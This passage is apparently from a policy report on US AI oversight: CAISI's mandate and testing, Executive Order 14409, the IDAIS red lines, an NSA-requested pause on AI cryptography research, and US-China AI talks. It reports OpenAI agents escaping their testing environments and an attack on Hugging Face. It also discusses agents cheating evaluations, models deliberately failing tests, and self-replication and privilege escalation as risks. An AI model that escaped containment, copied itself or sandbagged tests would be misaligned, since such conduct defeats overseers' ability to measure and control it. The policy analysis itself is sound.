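Whether CAISI's mandate covers the red lines depends largely on what Lutnick meant by "demonstrable" risks. He may have meant only risks that somebody has already shown in a working model, or also risks that testers could show if they looked. In June 2025 an official could easily have dismissed the risk of a model escaping its developer as speculation, but that has been harder since OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Lutnick also introduced his examples (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) with "such as", so the list is open. CAISI's staff could test a model for self-replication under their existing mandate, but it doesn't require them to.

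The turn to national security began before Trump's appointees took over. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce called TRAINS with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Self-replication and deception were not on that list either. But the institute described its concern as "national security and public safety", and the 2025 mandate omits the words "public safety".

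The second renaming changed hardly anything except vocabulary. In September 2026 Trump ordered all federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The mandate on NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference in the list of duties is that "NIST staff" replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which CAISI was supposed to work with.

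Scientists who write to the body could still be misunderstood because of the new vocabulary. Researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the government uses it to mean AI. In the government's language, a petition to prohibit superintelligence until somebody can show it is safe would be a petition to prohibit AI. Drafters can avoid the problem by describing the behaviour they want banned, as the Beijing signatories did. Giella found that some agencies still say "AI".

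### The same work or new priorities

Observers disagreed from the start about how much the first renaming changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models, write guidance and serve as industry's point of contact. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also thought the core mission would continue. In a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said the remaining challenge was to give the body enough resources and authority. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

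All three were judging a press release. CAISI has since done more than a year of work, and its agreements with companies support the views of FedScoop and Carson. Under Biden, the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters for a red-line test because a model that refuses to help with a nerve agent may still be able to explain how to make one, and testers need to measure that ability. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and by May the TRAINS taskforce had grown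 to include more than ten agencies.

CAISI's access to models has widened under an administration that removed "safety" from the agency's name. But CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, and the public cannot tell from the announcement whether it dropped any tests in the process.

The published evaluations fit Carvao's view better. NIST lists two pre-deployment evaluations that the AI Safety Institute carried out with its British counterpart under Biden. Since the first renaming, every listed evaluation whose summary names a model has been of Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, and then two from Z.ai.

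CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what the staff now measure. They judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026. They rated its general ability as similar to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025 and its hacking ability as similar to that of an Anthropic model from February 2026, which put China's best open model about six months behind in general and four months behind in hacking. They also tested its safeguards and security, with mixed results. A negotiator who wanted to limit dangerous hacking abilities on both sides could use figures like these. But the figures show how far China is behind the US, and an assessor checking a red line would need to know whether the model crosses a fixed threshold, whatever its rivals can do.

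Some of the staff's other work is closer to the scientists' concerns than the mandate suggests. Their research blog includes a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Such cheating differs somewhat from the deception that the Beijing signatories had in mind, but both mean that a score no longer shows what a model can do. More recently, CAISI issued key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

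The United States also still participates in the international network of institutes, which has likewise dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST has announced the network's list of good practices and open questions in measurement. These shared methods are useful to anyone who later wants to verify an agreement, but developing them is about as much as American staff can do while their mandate includes resisting foreign regulation.

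On balance, FedScoop and Carson were right about the testing, which continued and grew, and Carvao was right about its purpose. The staff do much the same technical work as before, but now mainly to protect national security and measure the American lead in AI. The public now learns more about the dangers of Chinese models than of American ones.

### The halt to public reports

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the body had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, reportedly in June. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), goes too far in saying that the body "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, and the guidance on incidents appeared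 under the new name.

The most likely explanation is that the body stopped reporting on American models but kept reporting on Chinese ones. This is an inference, since the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. Such a halt would not break any promise to the public. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Biden-era agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests either, so publication always depended on what the government and the companies were willing to release.

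One good reason for secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model helped testers break into a network could serve as instructions for attackers. The body could still publish whether a model had crossed a threshold without saying how. That would tell scientists a good deal about how close today's models are to self-replication. At present, they have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

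### Money, directors and the White House

The body receives $10 million a year. ABC News reported that this is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which puts the British figure at around $80 million. Britain has far fewer frontier developers to examine.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns and dismissed him within days. The Washington Post's sources said officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, according to a summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and was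 still doing both jobs in November.

Burns's case points to a hiring problem for any testing body. Most people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. If employment at an out-of-favour developer disqualifies candidates, the government will have few left to choose from, and they may wonder how long they would keep the job.

Meanwhile, the White House has become more involved with the body. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, said that around April Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage the body jointly: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who rejected global AI governance at the UN, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the body's senior officials to the White House, where they would report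 to both men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the AP that the body's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe growing White House involvement.

Closeness to the president has advantages for an office this small. Some observers told the AP that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The official who blamed coordination problems wanted the body's leaders nearer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. A finding that reaches Kratsios the same day is more likely to affect a decision than one that first goes through two layers of the Commerce Department. That speed would matter a great deal if testers found that a model could copy itself to outside servers. The arrangement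 would also bring the testers closer to the people who decide American policy on international limits.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the findings or soften them to please the companies. The AP quoted Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, as hoping that nonpartisan experts would do this work. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but the halt to reports makes the worry harder to dismiss because readers can't notice changes to findings they never saw. Other governments also have reason to doubt the results. If Washington ever offered its own tests as proof that American developers were keeping to a limit, Beijing would give little weight to results from an office that answered to the president's staff. Being close to the White House mostly gives the testers speed and influence at home, but a red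 line shared between states needs testers whom other countries can believe.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The administration's main attempt to see frontier models before their release is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, had become a major driver of the government's discussions, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the process.

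1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design of a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and of a threshold on those tests.
2. A developer with a new model may ask the government whether it reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
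4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems first.

Each step depends on the developer's consent. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Up to the third step, this looks much like the Venice scheme, with closer scrutiny for models above a threshold. But the order has no equivalent of the safety case. It sets no standard that the model must meet before the 30 days run out and contains no power to delay the model. Its tests also cover only hacking, one of the five Beijing lines, and leave out even the biological and chemical risks in CAISI's mandate.

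The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Secretary takes part through NIST's director, whom the three lead agencies must consult. Washington Technology noted that even this wording was added late, since it was missing from a draft Politico had obtained. The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software weaknesses. When the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, it did not list CAISI among the agencies involved, according to InternetUA. CAISI's mandate lets it lead unclassified tests, but the tests that now trigger early access are classified, and an intelligence agency makes the decision on them.

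This division of labour makes some sense, because the NSA employs some of the government's best hackers and knows which weaknesses matter to national defence. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency would both set the standard and judge which models meet it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. They could in principle also test for self-replication, if someone in government asked them to.

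The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme could also miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the problem.

### The unpublished framework and the September pact

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details of the framework's contents, and that industry representatives were due at the White House the next day to discuss it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the assessments concern offensive cyber abilities, as the order requires. Reuters wrote in October that the testing body plays a part in the framework but did not specify its role.

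By October 13 the administration had still not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders therefore could not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating developer can still share its model with foreign governments. The last point will determine whether American developers can still give the British institute early access, and so whether any foreign tester can check the American results.

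Conner also called the framework a de facto licensing system. That appears to contradict section 3(c), but recent events make it plausible. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. InternetUA reported that Lutnick lifted the ban before the end of the month, saying he was satisfied with the company's security plans. After this, a developer may feel that it cannot safely refuse a voluntary review. That pressure is real, but neither companies nor scientists can look up what would satisfy the government, including whether self-replication counts.

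On September 29 the administration presented a second voluntary arrangement, a safety accord with leading AI companies, and Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' conduct.

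Self-policing has some value because the companies know their models better than any official does, and several already stop or slow work when a test alarms them. But under this pact the developer judges its own breaches, at the moment when a competitor's next release makes stopping most expensive. The Beijing signatories wanted the developer to prove its case to somebody else. CAISSI was available for that role, but the administration has not publicly assigned it to check the pact.

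### Which of the four jobs the body can still do

CAISI is best at testing, and its agreements with companies suggest it can do more of it than the AI Safety Institute could. It can examine unreleased models with their safeguards off, call on weapons experts across the government, and compare its methods with those of allied institutes. Its tests already cover much of the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks, although the NSA now makes the decisive judgement on hacking. CAISI could add a test for self-replication without a new law or mandate. But with $10 million in funding and no permanent director, it would probably have to drop other work to do so, and the scientists might never see the results.

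CAISI can take only limited, technical proposals. Lutnick made it the point of contact for industry, but scientists who want something prohibited have no equivalent channel. It does work with outsiders, and has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. A proposed method for measuring self-replication, with a threshold and some trial results, would fit its duties far better than a proposed ban. Decisions about what to prohibit belong at a higher level of government. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, and its members are better placed than CAISI's staff to raise a prohibition with him.

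The testing body has little room to negotiate with other governments. Its staff can agree on measurement practices with foreign colleagues, which would be useful under any later treaty. But its mandate requires it to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation by foreign governments. An official who thought a ban on self-copying systems was necessary could argue that this clause does not apply, but doing so would take some courage with Kratsios jointly in charge.

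CAISI cannot bind anyone, and neither could the AI Safety Institute, but it could affect developers indirectly. It agreed to support the evaluation of models that federal agencies buy, so a developer whose model does poorly might lose government customers. Under Lutnick's 2025 statement, CAISI is also to coordinate regularly with the bureau that administers export controls, the kind of power his department used against Anthropic in June. A finding by CAISI's testers could inform an order of that kind, but the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to issue or lift it.

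## Presenting red lines as national security threats

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, but some of its officials test models for hacking skills and for the ability to help with weapons. Scientists who want Washington to listen could therefore restate a red line as a threat the administration already recognises. For example, they would ask officials to stop criminals from using AI to shut down a water system, and wait until later to ask for a treaty. The latest IDAIS text, signed in London in April 2026, is the best example of what such a restatement keeps and loses.

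### The London statement

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from April 17 to 19. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, published the full statement on its website in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement's central claim is that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. By non-state actors, the signatories mean individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. They had in mind attacks that close hospitals or cut off water and electricity. They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide.

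The signatories expected the same pattern in biology, but more slowly. In two years, they wrote, frontier models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in lab work. Models trained on genomes had generated viable new organisms. But by mid-2025, models could help non-experts with only some steps of laboratory work. The signatories therefore wrote that AI "may" put dangerous biology within reach of new actors, while they stated the cyber forecast almost without qualification.

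Officials soon heard the cyber forecast from other sources. In June, allied intelligence bodies warned in a joint statement that the timeline was "not years, it is months", as reported in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies said organisations had months to prepare, and they too mentioned hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). These warnings mean that a US security official would find little to dispute in the scientists' opening claim, although they don't independently confirm it, because everyone was reacting to the same few models and some of the companies sell security services.

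Most of the London recommendations are also familiar to such an official. On cyber risk, the signatories wanted governments to harden critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test frontier models, and share information about attacks with industry and each other. Developers would give vetted defenders early access to new models so they could fix weaknesses, and would check the identity of anyone using the most capable models. On biology, the signatories wanted developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests and to remove the most hazardous material from the training data of open models. Authorities would get early access to risky models under a tiered system like the biosafety levels used for laboratories. Screening of synthetic DNA orders would become mandatory, which goes further than the AI Action Plan's requirement for federally funded laboratories.

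The most demanding recommendation is that governments and developers jointly set levels of cyber capability that trigger tests and, where warranted, a delay in release. The signatories wanted these thresholds "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They did not specify the parties to the compact, which might be a contract between a government and a company, a statute or an agreement between states. The official Chinese translation uses *qiyue*, a word for a contract or covenant, and doesn't settle the question. The distinction matters greatly in the United States because an agency can sign a contract with a willing company under its existing powers, while a general duty on companies needs an act of Congress.

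About six weeks after the meeting, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set a threshold for models' hacking ability and gave trusted defenders early access, but required the developer's consent at every step. No source connects the order with the London text, and Anthropic's Mythos model is enough to explain it. Still, the US government adopted much of the London scheme without the compact that would have made it binding.

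No source reports that the scientists wrote the statement for Washington. The advances in AI hacking that spring are enough to explain their choice of subject. They also named the United States and China together as having "a particular responsibility for coordination", which would be an odd choice if they were trying to win over an administration that describes AI as a race against China.

### What happened to the five Beijing lines

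The words "red line" do not appear in the London statement. The signatories had mostly worried in Beijing about what an AI system might do, but in London they worried about what a person might do with one. The red lines that already involved an attacker or a weapon survived this change much better than the others.

| Beijing red line | What remains of it in London | What the signatories now ask for |
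|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The main subject | Tests before release, possible delay, identity checks on users, early access for defenders |
| Assisting weapon development | Biological weapons only, with nothing on chemical or nuclear ones | Stronger refusals, filtered training data, access for vetted users, DNA screening |
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A mention of "increasingly autonomous AI systems" in the last paragraph | Nothing specific |
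| Power seeking | Only the general mention of loss of control in the same paragraph | Nothing specific |
| Deception | No mention | Nothing, although the proposed tests assume that models show what they can do |

Even the red line on cyberattacks changed from a ban on a capability to a set of conditions for release. IDAIS's Beijing wording had ruled out any system able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Under the London scheme, a developer could release a model with strong hacking skills after a test, a delay and some repairs. This is ordinary risk regulation, which red lines were meant to go beyond. But a ban on the capability might already have come too late. According to the signatories, by April 2026 frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. A government that adopted the Beijing wording that month might have had to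 order companies to withdraw their best products.

The statement mentions loss of control in only one clause. The signatories wrote that the trouble in cyber should serve as a warning about biological risks and the "broader set of risks ahead", including loss of control. They had covered loss of control at length in earlier statements and did not withdraw any of those, but an official who read only this one would learn almost nothing about it.

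### Offices that could receive a security proposal

Three parts of the executive branch could plausibly consider a text like this. None had that purpose when the Beijing signatories drew up their list, and there is no public sign yet that any has taken up the London statement.

The most senior is the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts so that America, in Trump's words, "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A proposal that reached the Force would therefore reach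 people who can act on it, provided they agree with each other. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the Cabinet factions that the Force has to reconcile as fiercely divided.

The Force has no statutory authority, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October. At that meeting, its first, it also set up protocols, committees and a study of risks, Clayton told CNBC in an interview covered by *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026). It also told AI companies to report incidents and rogue behaviour by their models, and it is working to a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days began at that meeting, they end in mid-February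 2027.

The demand for reports of rogue behaviour is the best opportunity to introduce the red lines that London left out. A model that copies itself without permission is rogue by any ordinary definition. Scientists could give the Force a precise description of this behaviour and a test for recognising it. The Force could then add it to what companies must report without mentioning a treaty or a ban. Reporting is much weaker than prohibition, but Biden's executive order also began with it.

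The Force has some influence over developers through the safety accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 the leaders of the Force and of the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes a Semafor report, describes the accord as nonbinding. The scheme that the scientists proposed in Venice also included outside auditors, but they would have helped a public authority decide on a release, while under the accord the company hires the auditor without needing a public authority's approval for anything.

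The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the natural place to send a scientific argument. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from it, the White House told the Associated Press (ABC News, November). Federal law lets members of the public file written statements with such advisory committees, so the drafters of a red line could submit their text without an invitation. PCAST can only advise, but its report could define terms that officials would need later, such as what counts as human approval of a copy, and could treat loss of control as a subject in its own right.

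The security agencies have the most technical ability. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) called the National Security Agency (NSA) the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. That understates what the Commerce Department's testing body can do, but that body is tiny, while tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound. The NSA also answers to Clayton, so a concern raised there can reach the Force in few steps.

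### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA has already asked American companies to hold back a dangerous ability. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the mathematics protecting the internet is weaker than people had believed, and they told the government. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

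The NSA then asked the companies to stop their AI-powered cryptography research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused theirs in response, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. But VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

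Anthropic and OpenAI have not publicly confirmed a pause. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models (Anthropic, 2026). They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things, which suggests that any pause was reluctant.

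Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering going further, with security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limits on how commercial users can use models for cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

This is the clearest evidence so far that the administration will seek restraint on security grounds. At the UN in September, Kratsios had argued against pausing AI, but the NSA asked for a pause in one field, before any known attack, because of what models might soon be able to do. It also did not wait for China. One of Reuters' sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because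 foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. The administration makes the same argument against international limits generally, but here it evidently judged that the danger justified the risk of losing ground.

A pause at an agency's request is much weaker than a red line, because the NSA can withdraw the request at any time, the public does not know its terms, and no known law penalises a company that ignores it. The government also has an unusually direct interest in encryption, which protects its own secrets and which the NSA exists to break. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's right to decide but called encryption "a little bit of special case". A scientist who wanted the NSA to care about self-replication would have to show how it threatens something the agency already guards. The scientist could, for example, point out that if a model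 with code-breaking skills copied itself to an outside server, it would cause the leak officials fear without a spy having to steal anything.

### Risks without an attacker

All three neglected Beijing lines can be described in computer security terms. Unapproved replication resembles a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Security staff would call it privilege escalation when an agent gives itself administrator rights. A model that fails a test on purpose is evading inspection. An intelligence agency would be more likely to accept a proposal in these terms than one about power seeking, and the terms would not misrepresent the danger.

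The remedies for misuse are harder to apply to harm that the model itself causes. Many of the London measures on cyber and biological misuse try to keep a capable model away from dangerous people, through identity checks, vetted users and monitoring. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environments in July 2026, no customer was yet involved, so identity checks would not have stopped them. Protection against such an escape has to begin inside the company, during training and testing, with containment and a way to shut the system down. Governments that implemented every measure in the London statement could still be poorly prepared for one.

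Deception is the most damaging omission, because the other measures depend on tests that a model might fail on purpose. The London signatories could have asked for tests of concealment as part of the evaluation capacity they wanted. A security agency would probably have understood the request immediately, since its staff already assume that adversaries lie.

Security arguments can also be used against limits. An opinion piece, Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), argues that an administration that considers American primacy in AI essential to security can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. This fits Trump's description of the Force, which puts leading the world first. The cryptography pause is a narrow counterexample. On this evidence, officials will slow a particular ability that frightens them but resist anything that would slow American AI in general.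 They might accept a self-replication ban limited to copying outside the developer's control, but probably not the Beijing ban on unapproved self-improvement, because companies want AI to help build better AI.

### The cost of secrecy

When security agencies control a limit, outsiders may never learn what it is. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime and added that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He approved of how officials handled the encryption scare, and they may well have handled it sensibly. But companies and scientists already have to guess at the rules because the testing framework is unpublished, and they cannot see these individual decisions either.

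In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. In December, the company withheld its methods. Much of the difference is reasonable, since the July attacks did not affect any system in use and the later weaknesses are in cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic also kept publishing some of its work, and on November 30 it announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards.

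Partial disclosure also caused problems. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), bitcoin plunged after the NSA urged faster encryption upgrades on December 2, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. An unnamed US official had to assure people they did not need to hoard food.

Secrecy is a particular problem for IDAIS because its members come from several countries. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. If Washington also classified work on self-replication, Chinese scientists who helped write the limit on it could not see the American tests for it. The London signatories wanted the leading AI jurisdictions to share indicators of AI-enabled threats with each other. An NSA rule that sent every important finding to the agency first would make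 this harder, and Beijing would reasonably suspect the Americans of keeping the best attacks for themselves.

### Whether tests for one risk serve the others

Supporters of the security approach can reply that testing capacity built for one risk is useful for others. The London signatories called for domestic capacity to evaluate cyberattack abilities and biological misuse. Staff hired for that work could later examine other behaviour, and the government would already have agreements with developers, secure computers and access to unreleased models.

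The reply is largely right about self-replication. Most steps in a replication test, such as getting credentials for another computer, resemble something hacking tests already measure, and NSA testers could link them into a single exercise. The procedure for thresholds would carry over too, since an agency that can ask for early access to a model because the model hacks well could also ask because it copies itself well.

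Biological tests are less useful for this purpose because they mostly measure how much a model helps a person, which reveals little about what the model would do unasked. To test for deception, testers have to compare a model's behaviour when it appears to detect that it is being watched with its behaviour when it doesn't, or look for signs of concealment in its internal workings. A team that has only run hacking exercises would have to learn these methods, though it would already have the right access.

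The reply also depends on somebody asking for the extra tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the classified assessment covers only advanced hacking ability, which already gives the NSA's staff plenty to examine. The Super Intelligence Force could request a replication test as part of its study of risks, and PCAST could recommend one in its report. Both documents are still being prepared, so this is a good time for scientists to send a short technical proposal with the test already designed.

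## The US-China government talks on AI risk

The NSA could ask American companies to pause their cryptography research, but it had no way to ask Chinese ones. Only an agreement between the two governments could restrain developers in both countries. In September 2026, the Trump administration agreed to hold talks with China on AI risk, in the same week that Trump told the UN General Assembly he rejected any global scheme to control AI. The White House calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, and China calls them the China-US AI Dialogue.

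### How the talks restarted

The Biden administration's channel with China produced one session, in Geneva in May 2024. Neither the channel nor the State Department post that helped run it survived the change of president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a man who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks recalled that the team did not seem particularly interested.

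Anthropic's Mythos model changed that in the spring of 2026. Officials said in the same article that alarm over the model in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. During the visit, he and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments. By September, Xiao (2026) was still remarking, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, on how long the two leading AI powers had gone without talks. The officials' explanation is plausible, since Mythos was also a major reason for Trump's June order on early access to frontier models. They were worried about hacking, the main subject of the London statement a few weeks earlier, rather than systems that copy themselves.

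Sources told Reuters before the first meeting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The consultant Paul Triolo expected little from the meeting beyond basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model.

Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Despite its headline, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is a report on trade talks that mentions AI only in one closing line.

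Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He hoped they would reach a common view of the main risks, including rogue agents and non-state actors. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face and said the labs could slow down at any time. A year after Kratsios had dismissed existential risk at the UN, the head of an American delegation was discussing rogue agents with China, although he still regarded controlling them as the companies' job.

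### What the two governments agreed in Washington

On September 24, the morning of his White House summit with Xi, Trump posted about leaving AI exactly where it was and said this was China's position too, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The same day, Xi said the development of AI must always stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He proposed no specific limit, but his words hardly fit Trump's description of China's position.

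Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that Friday the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both AI passages, which differ in a few words.

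| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the communication channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept "AI". The difference could matter because a Chinese official who takes "superintelligence" in its usual sense might not count an ordinary AI agent hacking a hospital as a superintelligence incident.

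The two texts are nearly identical in substance, and both promise little. The governments promised to "exchange views" on risks and benefits and to set up the channel, but not to limit models, test them or share test results. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists AI as one of eight outcomes of the visit. The two armed forces are to get a more formal arrangement, a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

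Three days after the texts came out, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported this remark and his description of AI's threat to humanity as a "hoax". He did not contradict the agreement, since he had promised to exchange views, not to govern AI jointly. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder how much authority Bessent had to go further.

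### How an incident channel would work

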